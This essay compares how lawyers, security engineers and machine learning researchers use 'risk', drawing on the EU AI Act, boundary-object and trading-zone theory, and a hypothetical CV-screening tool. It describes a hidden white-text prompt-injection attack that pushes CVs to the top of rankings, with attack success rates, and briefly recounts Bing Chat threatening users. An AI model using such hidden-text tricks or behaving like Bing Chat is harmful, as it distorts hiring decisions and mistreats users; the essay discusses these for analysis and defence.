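# How Legal, Security and Machine Learning Experts Talk Past Each Other about AI Risk

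## Three professions and what each means by risk

Organisations that build or buy artificial intelligence (AI) rarely let one kind of expert decide whether to use it. A lawyer reads the contract and the law, a security engineer looks for ways to break or abuse the product, and a machine learning researcher, who builds programs that learn patterns from data, measures how often it goes wrong. The organisation then wants a single answer on whether it can use the product, but the experts often mean different things by the words they share. "Risk" is the most important of these words because most reviews, regulations and contracts about AI depend on it.

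Members of each profession also disagree with one another, so any account of how lawyers or engineers think describes a tendency that many of them do not share.

### An invented example

A hypothetical company sells software for screening job applications. An employer uploads the applications, and the software recommends interviewing or rejecting each applicant. Before selling it, the company tested it on 500 past applicants. The recommendations matched the human recruiters' original decisions in 400 cases, so the company advertises 80% accuracy.

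The company tested only the model, so its 80% figure doesn't cover the rest of the system the employer buys. The model is the trained component that takes in text and produces a recommendation. The system is the whole product, including the model, the upload page, the stored applicant files, the filters and the recruiter who acts on the recommendation or approves it without reading it. If the upload page drops the second page of every CV, applicants lose interviews even though the model is as accurate as before.

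### Lawyers

A lawyer advising a client wants to know who could bring a claim, under which law, and what it would cost. In *Drawing Out Legal Risks*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how US lawyers do this for medical AI tools by sending eight health lawyers invented situations, which the profession calls fact patterns. In one, a hospital's translation tool is supposed to remove patient details from a message before an outside language model translates it, but it later emerges that the model received them. The lawyers were asked which claims the patient had and against whom, how the doctor could defend against them, and which missing facts would change the outcome. They answered in written memos because lawyers are trained not to assess risk on the spot.

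These lawyers examined the whole situation, including the software, for harm that existing law recognises. They asked, for instance, whether the hospital had required the doctor to use the tool. If it had, the doctor is legally expected to exercise less due diligence, which is the investigation and care that one can reasonably ask of a person. A doctor who chose the tool freely has to understand more about how it works. The doctor's legal risk therefore differs between the two cases, even though the software is identical and fails equally often. Mansi and colleagues define "legal exposure" along these lines, as the risk or liability that a party faces in litigation, including damages and penalties. In this sense, risk always falls on a particular party. The evidence for it is mostly documents, such as contracts, consent forms, training records and hospital policy. The analysis is finished,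 at least until the facts change, when the memo covers the full range of possible claims and the client knows what to do about them.

Eight lawyers from one field in one country, answering prompts that told them to look for claims, cannot represent a whole profession. European product law defines risk differently. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, a definition that mentions neither claims nor parties. Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, calls the Act "a product safety legislation at heart", which explains the difference. A lawyer preparing a compliance file under the Act would use "legal risk" to mean hazards to the job applicant, while a litigator would use it to mean the client's exposure to claims from that applicant.

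### Security engineers

Security engineers usually start with a person who wants to do damage. Their basic document is the threat model, which states who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what the defender is protecting. For the screening tool, it might list an applicant who wants an interview and can only submit a CV, a thief who wants thousands of home addresses and can send requests to the upload page, and a recruiter with a login who wants to raise a friend's score.

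The engineers then sort the possible damage under three properties. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can read it. Integrity means that nobody alters data or results without permission. Availability means that the service works when its users need it. The thief attacks confidentiality, the recruiter attacks integrity, and somebody who floods the upload page on the closing date attacks availability.

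The security profession has defined risk in writing many times. The glossary entry *risk*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects more than two dozen definitions from the institute's own publications, many of them nearly identical. The most common one defines risk as a measure of how much a possible event threatens an entity, typically a function of the event's impact and likelihood. Several add a note that ties the risk to a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Others are quite different. One defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and another, from a document on cryptography, defines it as the highest acceptable probability that a forged message passes a check.

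Most of these definitions contain the word "likelihood", but they are less similar to the European legal definition than that makes them look. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains why. A large enough record of past accidents gives reasonable estimates of how often each kind will happen. Past failures are a much poorer guide to attacks because attackers change their methods. Attackers also deliberately look for the weakest point. If ordinary use would trigger a fault once in a million times, an attacker who controls the trigger can exploit it every time. Security engineers therefore tend to reason from the worst case. One of the definitions that NIST lists fits this reasoning better than the rest, since it makes likelihood depend on how easy the attack is and how often attackers are currently trying it.

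Suppose an odd phrase, hidden in white text on a white page, pushes any CV to the top of the screening tool's ranking and appears by chance in one application in a million. A random test of 500 applications has about a one in two thousand chance of including it. The 80% would look the same with or without the fault. After someone posts the phrase on a job-seekers' forum, how often it appears depends on how many people read the forum.

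It is not always clear who counts as an attacker. Qi and colleagues concede a grey area that includes users who feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun. Job applicants who copy a tip from a forum would fall into it too. Qi and colleagues also extend the term "threat model" to accidents, which many security engineers would find odd.

Security engineers treat a working attack as conclusive evidence. If skilled people make a serious attempt and fail, they accept that as weaker evidence that the system is secure, but only against the attackers listed in the threat model. Engineers stop work when the risk is low enough for the organisation to accept, and resume when a new method of attack appears.

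### Machine learning researchers

In machine learning, risk is a technical term with a formula, and the formula has nothing to do with lawsuits or intruders. Vladimir Vapnik set it out in *Principles of Risk Minimization*. A learning machine receives an input x and gives a response f(x, w), where w stands for the adjustable settings that training fixes. A loss function L gives a number for how far the response is from the correct answer y. The risk is the expected value of that loss over all the cases that could come up:

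R(w) = ∫ L(y, f(x, w)) dP(x, y)

Here P is the probability distribution from which the cases come. Nobody knows P. The researcher has only a finite set of examples, so Vapnik's principle replaces the true risk with the average loss on those examples, called the empirical risk:

E(w) = (1/ℓ) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ, w))

where ℓ is the number of examples. Training then means choosing w to make this average small. A researcher who reports having "minimised the risk" may mean precisely this and nothing more.

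Researchers keep two sets of data because of the gap between R and E. The model learns from the training data, and the researcher measures the finished model on test data, which are held back during training. Domke points out in *Learning Theory*, a set of university lecture notes, that the usual recipe of choosing a model, choosing a loss and fitting the data doesn't include a proof that performance on training data indicates anything about performance on test data. A model flexible enough to memorise its examples can score perfectly on them and badly on everything else.

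For the screening tool, let the loss be 1 for a wrong recommendation and 0 for a right one. The model got 100 of the 500 past applicants in the test data wrong, so the estimated risk is 100/500, or 0.20. If the 500 were a random sample of the applicants the tool will screen, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy would be about 76% to 84%. The researcher would call this result sound. But the calculation treats rejecting a strong candidate and inviting a weak one as equally bad, unless somebody decides to weight them differently.

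That calculation holds only if new applicants resemble the 500, who applied in the past, perhaps for other jobs in a better labour market. Researchers call it distribution shift when the cases a model handles in use come from a different distribution than the cases it was trained and tested on. The 0.20 then describes only the earlier applicants. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts machine learning with aircraft, for which engineers can guarantee an extremely low chance of failure. It argues that machine learning has no comparable guarantees, so a system may fail in a situation nobody foresaw.

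Researchers disagree about how much this matters. A theorist wants a proof about R. Many people who build products are satisfied with a good score on fresh test data, while a safety researcher may treat that score as a starting point. Still, most people in the field tend to examine the model, accept measurement on held-out data as evidence, and consider the question answered once the model scores well against the alternatives.

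### "The residual risk is low"

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards, and someone has to judge it acceptable. Suppose the file for the screening tool ends with the sentence "The residual risk is acceptable." The company's lawyer takes this to mean that a rejected applicant who sues would probably get little, or that the company has breached no duty. The security engineer takes it to mean that a capable attacker is unlikely to reach the applicants' files or tamper with the scores. The researcher takes it to mean that the error rate on test data is small.

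A lawyer, a security engineer and a machine learning researcher could all sign a statement that an AI system is low-risk, and any one of them could be right while the other two were wrong. A contract that moves liability from the AI company to the employer using its model reduces the company's exposure but corrects none of the model's mistakes. A model with 99% accuracy can run on a server that anyone can log into. The three mean different things by risk, so to prove the statement false, the lawyer would point to a lost case, the engineer to a break-in and the researcher to a worse score on a new test.

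### The EU AI Act and its dates

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, uses "risk" as the name of a legal class. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four levels: unacceptable (banned), high, limited, and minimal or no risk. A system can be classed as high-risk through EU product law, for example as a safety component of a regulated product (Annex I of the Act), or because its use is on a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment (Annex III). The European Commission gives an example almost identical to the invented tool, software that scores and ranks candidates for recruiters who keep the final say. Software that only organises CVs into a searchable database can fall under an exception. The provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, has to run a risk management process for as long as the system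 is in use. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. Any remaining risk must be at a level that "is judged to be acceptable".

The high-risk label depends on what the system is for, so a better test score would not remove it. A researcher who responds to the label by citing a low error rate is treating it as a claim about accuracy.

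These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and signed on 8 July 2026, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Most of the standards are still missing. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, one harmonised standard for high-risk systems has been published.

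A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The European Union's explanation of this grace period refers to the "type and model" of an AI system, using "model" as it is used for cars. If one unit is on sale before the date, the grace period also covers later units of the same model. Elsewhere the Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", where the word means the trained component. A researcher who retrains the screening tool on this year's applicants would say that the company now has a new model. The lawyer would have to judge whether the tool's design has changed significantly, and the explanation of the grace period includes no rule for retraining.

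### Where the three meet

Contracts are one place where the professions' ideas of risk meet. Mansi and colleagues describe how a US hospital needs a signed agreement with a software vendor on how the vendor will use and protect patient information, and how a federal rule also requires the hospital to analyse threats to its electronic records. If the hospital does that analysis badly and data leak, it faces costly notification duties, so the lawyer's risk depends on whether a security engineer did the work properly. Test scores can also acquire legal meaning. In the European Commission's text of the definitions, sales materials help determine a system's intended purpose, and "performance" means the ability to achieve that purpose. If a brochure promises that a product will find the best candidates with 80% accuracy, a researcher's measurement on 500 people becomes a statement about what the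 product is for.

Standards committees, where specialists write the technical documents that regulators rely on, bring the professions together more slowly. The AI Act requires thresholds "appropriate to the intended purpose" but gives no figures, so the people drafting a standard have to decide how specific to make the thresholds and which profession's terms to use.

Inside companies, the three professions usually share their views of risk through the risk register and the launch review. A risk register is a table of known risks, typically listing each one's owner, scores for likelihood and impact, and what the company has done about it. The likelihood column may contain a lawyer's guess about a lawsuit, an engineer's view of how hard an attack would be, and an error rate from a test, all converted to "low", "medium" or "high". The launch review is the meeting or sign-off before release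 where legal, security and engineering staff each give their view, often with the register in front of them.

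## Boundary objects, trading zones and interactional expertise

People who fill in a risk register or sit in a launch review often reach a decision even though they mean different things by "risk". People in museums and physics laboratories have long worked together in a similar way. The sociologists and historians who studied them developed three ideas that help separate harmless differences in meaning from misleading ones.

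### A museum that worked without agreement

In 1908 Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist and heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley. She chose the zoologist Joseph Grinnell as its first director. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, used the museum's letters and field notes to study how it kept working even though the people it relied on wanted very different things from it.

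Grinnell wanted to explain how changes in the environment drive evolution. For this he needed many animals, collected over decades, each with a record of the place and date of capture. Alexander wanted to document California's wildlife before farms and towns replaced it, and took little interest in the theory. The amateur collectors enjoyed the expeditions and hoped scientists would take their conservation work seriously. Trappers wanted money, and Alexander complained that they broke the animals' skulls. The university's administrators judged the museum by the funding and prestige it brought, which annoyed Alexander.

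Star and Griesemer concluded that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation", in science or any other work. The museum managed without consensus partly by using standard methods. Grinnell gave collectors strict instructions for preserving and labelling animals and keeping a notebook. The instructions explained how to do the work but not why, so a collector who knew nothing about evolutionary theory could still supply Grinnell with usable data.

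The museum also depended on what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects. A boundary object is a thing or term that several groups share and each uses in its own way, so that they can cooperate without agreeing on its meaning. In their words it is "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" and still "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". Its structure is loose while the groups use it together and becomes tight when one group works with it alone. They found four types at the museum and didn't think the list was complete:

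- A repository is an indexed collection, such as a library or the museum itself. People take what they need from it without having to settle their different purposes.
- An ideal type is a diagram, atlas or description that fits no single case exactly. The example is the species. No animal in a drawer matches it in every detail, but collectors and theorists can both use it to talk about the same kind of animal.
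- Coincident boundaries have the same outline and different contents. Everyone worked on California, but the collectors' maps showed campsites and trails, while the biologists filled the same outline with ecological "life zones".
- Standardised forms let scattered people record the same information. Collectors filled one in whenever they obtained an animal.

A company that sells AI also has boundary objects. A log of past failures is a repository, and the risk register is a standardised form. The product under review has coincident boundaries, since everyone agrees which product it is, but the lawyer thinks of it as a set of contracts and duties while the security engineer thinks of it as a set of ways an attacker could get in.

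Grinnell asked for facts, such as the place of capture, that any careful collector would record in the same way. In the register's likelihood column, however, the three professions answer different questions on the same scale, so a later reader can't tell which question a "medium" answers.

Star and Griesemer admit that their account has a managerial bias. The university kept Grinnell's and Alexander's papers, but the collectors' records are scattered, so the cooperation may have looked less smooth to a trapper. They also note that groups can settle their differences by imposing one view or silencing the others.

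After the term "boundary object" became popular, Star (2010) objected to how people were using it, in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, also published in English as *This is Not a Boundary Object*. The original concept had three parts. The first was interpretive flexibility, meaning that groups can understand the same thing differently. The second was the arrangement of work and information that the groups need the object for. The third was the movement back and forth between the loose shared version and the tailored version that each group makes for itself. Star complained that most users of the term had kept only the flexibility, and added that the concept is useful only at some scales.

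To call "risk" a boundary object by this standard, someone would have to show which shared task the word supports and how each profession moves between the shared version and its own. Finding three definitions in three textbooks isn't enough. The likelihood column is a better candidate because people fill it in and then act on it. But if nobody can trace a "medium" rating back to the lawyer's memo or the researcher's test, the column lacks one of Star's three parts.

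### Trading without a common view

Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists on opposite sides of a revolution in theory cannot fully translate each other's terms. In *Trading Zone*, the historian of physics Peter Galison pointed out that the same problem should arise within physics even when there is no revolution. Theorists, experimenters and instrument makers have separate journals and conferences, and they often disagree about which things exist and what counts as showing that they do. By Kuhn's criteria they should hardly be able to talk, yet they work together all the time.

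His answer is the trading zone, a setting where groups with different languages and standards coordinate particular exchanges without adopting each other's views. He took the idea from anthropology. In southern Colombia, some peasants secretly had banknotes baptised, believing the notes would return to them and bring others along. The landowners who ran shops thought of money in the ordinary commercial way, but the two groups could still agree on the price of eggs.

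His example from physics concerns the word "mass". In the early twentieth century, Max Abraham and Hendrik Lorentz believed that an electron's mass came entirely from its own electromagnetic field. Albert Einstein dropped that project and built a theory on measurements with clocks and rulers. The experimenters Kaufmann and Bucherer measured the mass of fast electrons by bending their paths with electric and magnetic fields. When Kaufmann's results went against Lorentz's theory, Lorentz wrote that he had to abandon his hypothesis. Einstein doubted that Kaufmann had done the experiment well, but he still calculated what his own theory predicted for it. Each side knew that the other meant something different by "mass", but they all agreed on what to measure and which results would count against which theory.

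The most detailed case is the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which developed radar during the Second World War. It opened in late 1940, and engineers and physicists sat at neighbouring desks from the start. One physicist wrote at the time that seminars gave too little detail to be useful and that people either found written reports too detailed or didn't read them. He wanted the specialists to work in the same group.

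Julian Schwinger, a theorist at the laboratory, had to produce rules for calculating with microwaves. The usual circuit theory failed because microwaves have wavelengths about the size of ordinary electrical components. He began with the fundamental equations of electromagnetism but gradually adopted the engineers' practice of replacing a complicated device in their calculations with a simple imaginary circuit that had the same input and output. The resulting jargon combined pieces of field theory and circuit engineering and was new to both professions. After the war, Schwinger used the same strategy in the quantum theory of electrons and light, leaving out whatever didn't affect the measurement.

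Galison compares this jargon to a pidgin, a simplified language that groups put together from their own languages to trade. Linguists call a pidgin a creole when children grow up speaking it and it becomes rich enough for everything they need to say. The Motu people of Papua New Guinea used a simplified form of their language with trading partners. Colonial police later adopted and extended it, and people they had arrested took it home to their villages. In Galison's view, microwave electronics went through similar stages. It began as a working jargon in wartime seminars and became a field that students could train in without first learning field theory or traditional radio engineering.

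Many such languages die out. Galison (2010), in *Trading with the Enemy*, mentions Korean-English pidgins that vanished when the Korean War ended, and "neutronics", a field that nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped to found after 1945. He also describes the smallest trading zone he can imagine, a single number. Around 1990, mathematicians and string theorists both counted curves of a certain type on the same geometrical object. The physicists got 317,206,375 and the mathematicians 2,682,549,425. Neither group could follow the other's method. The mathematicians then found an error in their computer program, and their corrected answer matched the physicists'. Joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed.

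A shared number exposed the mistake because both groups had calculated the same quantity independently. Severity scores in a launch review won't expose a mistake this way if the lawyer and the engineer are scoring different events. If both choose 3 out of 5, the matching scores can even hide the fact that they mean different things.

Critics told Galison that the word "trade" suggests a voluntary deal between equals. He replied that war forced the radar physicists and engineers together, and that the physicists ran the programme and had far more prestige. Some linguists think that when groups of unequal power come into contact, the weaker group often supplies the grammar and the stronger group the vocabulary. Galison suspects that something similar happened with radar, where the engineers supplied the methods of calculation and the physicists the terms. If he is right, an AI risk policy written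 in legal language could rest mostly on an engineer's way of sorting problems, or the other way round.

### Talking like a specialist

The sociologist Harry Collins spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, and towards the end of the 1990s he noticed that he was joining in their technical conversations. He called this ability interactional expertise, which means being fluent enough in a specialism's language to discuss the work well without being able to do it. People who can do the work have contributory expertise.

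*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) gives an example of how far Collins's interactional expertise went. In 2000 he argued heatedly with Barry Barish, who directed LIGO, the project to build gravitational-wave detectors. Collins relied on the reasoning of a disaffected LIGO scientist and insisted that Barish couldn't learn enough from a 40-metre prototype about noise in detectors four kilometres long. Barish answered that the prototype was already nearly sensitive enough and that the rest was engineering. Collins couldn't have built either machine, but he could put a serious objection to the person in charge and understand the reply.

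Collins and his colleagues also tested this ability. Gorman, Calleja-López and colleagues (2013), in *Integrating Ethicists and Social Scientists into Cutting Edge Research and Technological Development*, report that in an online question-and-answer exchange, judges chose Collins as the gravitational-wave physicist slightly more often than they chose the real physicist. The exchange tested only talk and involved no mathematics or equipment.

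Collins and Evans go further with their strong interactional hypothesis, which holds that someone who has learned only the language of a field can, in principle, become indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test of language. They offer this as a bold conjecture to provoke experiments, and they now think it needs changing for people with some conditions present from birth. They also suspect that the fluency fades without regular contact with practitioners. Galison agrees that outsiders can learn to converse at this level, but he thinks they learn the simplified register that specialists use with one another when they leave the calculations aside. If Collins and Evans are right, a lawyer in a launch review who has had enough exposure to the field can judge a researcher's reasoning about a test. On Galison's account, the lawyer may follow the conversation well and still miss whatever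 the researchers leave out of it.

Gorman and colleagues describe how someone starts to acquire this fluency. Shannon Conley, a political scientist, joined a genetics laboratory in Vancouver for three months. Its members took her for an ethics expert and feared she had come to dig up dirt on them. She also couldn't find the meaning of their jargon online. So she learned to run a standard procedure for copying DNA, and her mentor photographed her result as a model for others. She later led a laboratory meeting on responsible innovation. These are the participants' own accounts of projects they consider successes, so they are better evidence of how outsiders gain access than of how often they succeed in gaining it.

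Collins and Evans worry about "lite" uses of all three ideas, in which a writer names a trading zone or a boundary object as if the name explained how people managed to work together. They also object to unsupported claims to interactional expertise. In a company, a manager who has picked up the terms "threat model" and "held-out data" without spending time with the people who use them may sound as if they share the specialists' meaning, which gives the specialists less reason to explain themselves.

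### Who chooses the language

In their 2007 article *Trading Zones and Interactional Expertise*, Collins, Evans and Michael Gorman, a psychologist who studies scientific collaboration, sorted trading zones along two axes. One axis runs from free cooperation to coercion, and the other is whether the groups end up with a shared language or keep a mixture of languages. Together these give four kinds of zone.

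| | Free cooperation | Coercion |
|---|---|---|
| Shared language | Interlanguage: the groups build a new common language, as in biochemistry | Subversive: one group's language displaces the other's |
| Separate languages | Fractionated: the groups share only certain objects, or rely on people with interactional expertise | Enforced: one group makes the other take part, and little understanding passes between them |

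A review that relies on a risk register and one lawyer fluent in the engineers' technical language would be a fractionated trading zone. A company is closer to the enforced type if its engineers fill in a legal form because they can't release the product otherwise, and have no idea what the lawyers do with the answers. Both companies might produce the same completed form, but they differ in whether an engineer can refuse a question or send it back because it makes no sense for the product.

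Paul Carlile, a management scholar who studied product development, drew a distinction that is more useful for deciding what to do about a particular mismatch. In *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (2004) he described three kinds of boundary between specialists:

- At a syntactic boundary the groups lack a common code, or have one and need only to pass information through it. A security engineer who doesn't know an abbreviation in a contract can look it up.
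- At a semantic boundary they use the same words and interpret them differently. They have to work out and translate each other's meaning.
- At a pragmatic boundary they have different interests, and what one group learns threatens knowledge or work in which another has invested. They have to negotiate, and some of them have to change what they do.

A glossary can solve a syntactic problem, and sometimes a semantic one, but it does little at a pragmatic boundary. Suppose the lawyer in a hiring-software company wants to delete old applications to reduce the harm of a data leak, and the researcher wants to keep them as training data. They may already agree on what "retention period" means, and a better definition won't help them decide how long to keep the files.

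### When a difference in meaning does damage

The argument that mismatched words lead to bad decisions needs three premises:

1. The groups mean different things by the same word or sentence.
2. They don't know that they differ.
3. The decision depends on the part of the meaning where they differ.

If all three are true, at least one group would have made the opposite choice about whether to accept something if it had understood the others. The outcome may still be good by luck.

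Comparing definitions can show that the groups mean different things, but that alone proves nothing about the decision. The Berkeley museum depended on such differences. If Grinnell had insisted that trappers and patrons share his idea of a specimen, he would have collected fewer. The physicists who measured the electron also disagreed about mass without spoiling the measurement.

Even a difference that nobody notices may do no harm. Zeitlyn (2026), in *Trading Zones Between Thick and Thin*, describes the anthropologist João Pina-Cabral's work on Macao, where Portuguese and Chinese residents dealt with one another for centuries. When money changed hands for a child, they differed over whether this was slavery and what made a child somebody's own. Everyone believed they knew what was going on, and their continued dealings hid how differently they understood each other's actions. The case shows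 that misunderstanding can be stable, but not that it was harmless to everyone, least of all to the children.

The harmful combination is false agreement, in which two groups accept the same sentence but unknowingly expect different things to follow from it. Suppose the security engineer signs the sentence "The residual risk is acceptable" in the file for the CV-screening tool after checking only whether outsiders could reach the applicants' data. The lawyer and the researcher also sign, assuming that the engineer's signature covers applicants who manipulate their scores with hidden text. The company then releases the tool, though nobody has tested for hidden text. The lawyer would have held back the release if the engineer had added one sentence describing the check.

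Suppose the engineer had found the applicants' files open to anyone on the internet. The company would have stopped the release whatever the others believed about the signature. The same misunderstanding would have had no effect on the decision.

Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, describe a related idea, the "counterfeit boundary object". They argue that groups using a genuine boundary object know that their readings differ, while with a counterfeit one each group believes that the other reads the term as it does. They discuss psychological vocabulary for AI agents, such as "learning", "memory" and "trust". A model learns during training, which changes its internal settings. A deployed agent whose settings are fixed doesn't learn from its users in that sense, though it may store notes from earlier sessions. A manager who hears that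 "the agent learns" may expect it to mature with experience as an employee would, and may supervise it less closely over time.

Lasser-Chere and her co-authors acknowledge that their analysis is conceptual. They open with Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in February 2023 professed love to a journalist and threatened users. Microsoft explained that long conversations could confuse the model, and limited their length. The co-authors argue that this vocabulary made some technical remedies harder to see. They concede that they can't show that different words would have led to different engineering decisions, and that limiting the length of conversations was defensible anyway. The case therefore supports the claim that a word can carry unnoticed assumptions, but leaves open whether those assumptions affected a decision.

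Lasser-Chere and colleagues draw a sharper contrast between counterfeit and genuine boundary objects than Star and Griesemer's original definition supports. That definition doesn't require groups to know that they differ, and one advantage Star and Griesemer claim for repositories is that people needn't discuss their purposes. A boundary object can therefore support cooperation for years and then produce a false agreement when somebody relies on it for a new kind of decision. Lasser-Chere and colleagues also reserve their term for words that one discipline borrows from another, as AI governance borrowed "trust" from psychology. The term fits "risk" badly because lawyers, security engineers and machine learning researchers each have their own long-standing use of the word, though those different uses can also produce false agreement.

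### Other explanations for the same quarrel

When a review goes wrong, the people involved often say they talked past each other, a convenient explanation because it blames nobody. At least three other causes can lead to the same bad decision, and each should leave different traces in emails, minutes and drafts.

The groups may have opposed interests. A sales team that loses its bonus if the product is late and a security team that is held responsible for any break-in can understand each other and still disagree. In that case, each side can usually state the other's position accurately, and the dispute continues after they agree on definitions. People's positions also tend to depend on who bears the consequences of a delay or a failure. If the company charges break-ins to the sales team's budget and the team's view of "acceptable" changes within a week, the dispute had little to do with vocabulary.

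The professions may instead be competing for jurisdiction, meaning the right to decide a certain kind of question. Star and Griesemer observe that each group has only partial jurisdiction over what a shared object represents, and that the groups negotiate the overlaps. If a company classifies hidden text in CVs as a "security" problem, the security team gets the budget and the sign-off, whereas the researchers get them if it is an "accuracy" problem. If the professions are competing, the records should contain arguments about who signs, who chairs the meeting and who reports to whom. Each profession would propose a definition that lets it keep the decision, or that gives the decision to another group when the work is unpleasant.

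Deliberate vagueness is the hardest to tell from false agreement, because in both cases the final document contains a loose word that everybody accepted. Negotiators sometimes know they differ and choose the loose word to get a deal. Such vagueness can be honest and useful, as it was for the museum's ideal types. Evidence that it was deliberate can be found in earlier drafts, where somebody proposed a precise wording and somebody else struck it out, or in private notes that record each side's reading. Another sign is that nobody is surprised when the readings later diverge. The EU AI Act requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", a phrase that doesn't specify who judges. From the final text alone, a reader can't tell whether the legislators overlooked this, thought the answer was obvious, or left it open so that they could agree.

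Mixed cases are probably common. A vendor's lawyer may know that the customer takes "tested" to include testing against attacks, and say nothing. Only the customer has misunderstood, so this isn't false agreement. It is closer to a conflict of interest in which the vendor exploits the customer's vocabulary. A shared glossary would help only if the vendor wanted the customer to understand.

### Three questions for any case

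Anybody who blames a bad decision on vocabulary should be able to answer three questions about it.

The groups' definitions are a first clue to whether they understood the sentence differently, but people often work with a meaning that no glossary contains. A better test is to ask what each group would have done to check the sentence and which finding would have made it withdraw its agreement.

Documents from before the decision show more reliably than memories from after a failure whether the two sides knew they understood a term differently. An email in which someone asks "does this include attacks?" shows that somebody had noticed the difference. If nobody asked, and people on both sides were openly surprised when the difference came out, they probably hadn't noticed it.

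The best evidence that a decision depended on a misunderstanding is that the group reversed the decision as soon as somebody explained the difference in meaning, with nothing else having changed. Few records are that clear, so one usually has to ask whether the organisation had other sufficient reasons for the decision, such as a deadline, a budget, or an executive who had already promised the product to a customer.

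## Robustness

Suppose the company behind the CV-screening tool runs two more tests. In the first, it re-enters the 500 past applications in a customer's new form layout, and the tool's agreement with the recruiters' original decisions falls from 80% to 72%. In the second, it hides text in each of the original CVs to fool the model, and agreement falls to 35%. Many machine learning researchers would call both drops a lack of robustness. Under the reading of the EU AI Act that legal scholars have worked out in most detail, the drop to 72% concerns robustness and the drop to 35% concerns cybersecurity.

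### The gap between two scores

In machine learning, a model is robust if it keeps its performance when its inputs differ from those in its original test. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of robustness. Non-adversarial robustness means keeping performance when inputs change without anyone trying to mislead the model, as when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine whose images look slightly different, or scanning errors add noise to a document. Adversarial robustness means keeping performance when somebody alters an input to mislead the model, for instance by changing a few pixels of a photograph so that the model misreads it but people notice nothing.

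Researchers often measure both kinds by subtracting the accuracy on altered data from the accuracy on the original data:

gap = A(original) − A(altered)

A smaller gap means a more robust model. The screening tool has a gap of 8 percentage points for the new form and 45 points for the hidden text. Another form might produce a larger or smaller gap. The 45-point gap is a minimum because applicants can keep trying, and one who writes better hidden text than the company's testers did would push the score below 35%.

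Researchers don't always use the word this way. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reports that in computer vision, "robustness" can mean resistance to attacks or simply performance on held-out test data. In the second sense, the original 80% is already a robustness result. The paper also cites a technical report, adopted by the European standards bodies, that defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no finite set of tests could show.

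### The same test with a different metric

Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose the human recruiters had invited 100 of the 500 applicants and rejected the other 400, and the invited applicants count as suitable. Recall is the share of suitable applicants whom the tool recommends. Precision is the share of recommended applicants who are suitable. The new form could reach 72% accuracy in two very different ways.

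| Condition | Suitable applicants recommended (of 100) | Unsuitable applicants rejected (of 400) | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 60 | 340 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| New form, tool misses more suitable applicants | 20 | 340 | 72% | 20% | 25% |
| New form, tool recommends more unsuitable applicants | 60 | 300 | 72% | 60% | 38% |
| Hidden text in every CV | 100 | 75 | 35% | 100% | 24% |
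| A tool that rejects everyone | 0 | 400 | 80% | 0% | none |

The accuracy gap for the new form is 8 points in both cases, but the recall gap is 40 points in one and zero in the other. Hidden text raises recall from 60% to 100% because it makes the tool recommend almost everybody. A company that reported only recall could truthfully write that the tool's score improved under attack. A tool that rejects every applicant is useless, but it has no gap because its accuracy stays at 80% on any form and with any hidden text.

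Nolte and colleagues point out that a model can look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another. They compare this to "fairness hacking", the practice of choosing whichever measure makes a model look fair, and they want researchers to study "robustness hacking" too. The AI Act leaves room for it because providers have to declare their accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, but the Act neither defines accuracy nor prescribes a metric. The right metric depends on which mistakes matter. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a video filter for children, which should show nothing harmful even if it blocks some harmless videos. A shop that wants to catch most thieves may accept false alarms.

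A security engineer would probably ask for the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. *ResumeShield* (2026), a benchmark for hidden-text attacks on CV screening, counts an attack as successful only if the screening outcome changes. In the table, the tool correctly rejected 340 unsuitable applicants before the testers added hidden text and only 75 of them afterwards. The attack worked for 265 of the 340, or 78%.

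If one applicant in a hundred hides text, and those who do resemble the rest, overall accuracy is 0.99 × 80% + 0.01 × 35%, or 79.55%. A researcher who averages over the expected mix of applicants finds a loss of less than half a point, while the security engineer focuses on the fact that the trick works nearly four times out of five and anyone can copy it from a forum.

### What Article 15 requires

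Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Article 15(4) covers errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, including those that arise when it interacts with people. Article 15(5) covers attacks. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". It also lists attacks that providers must address where appropriate, such as tampering with training data and designing inputs to make a model err.

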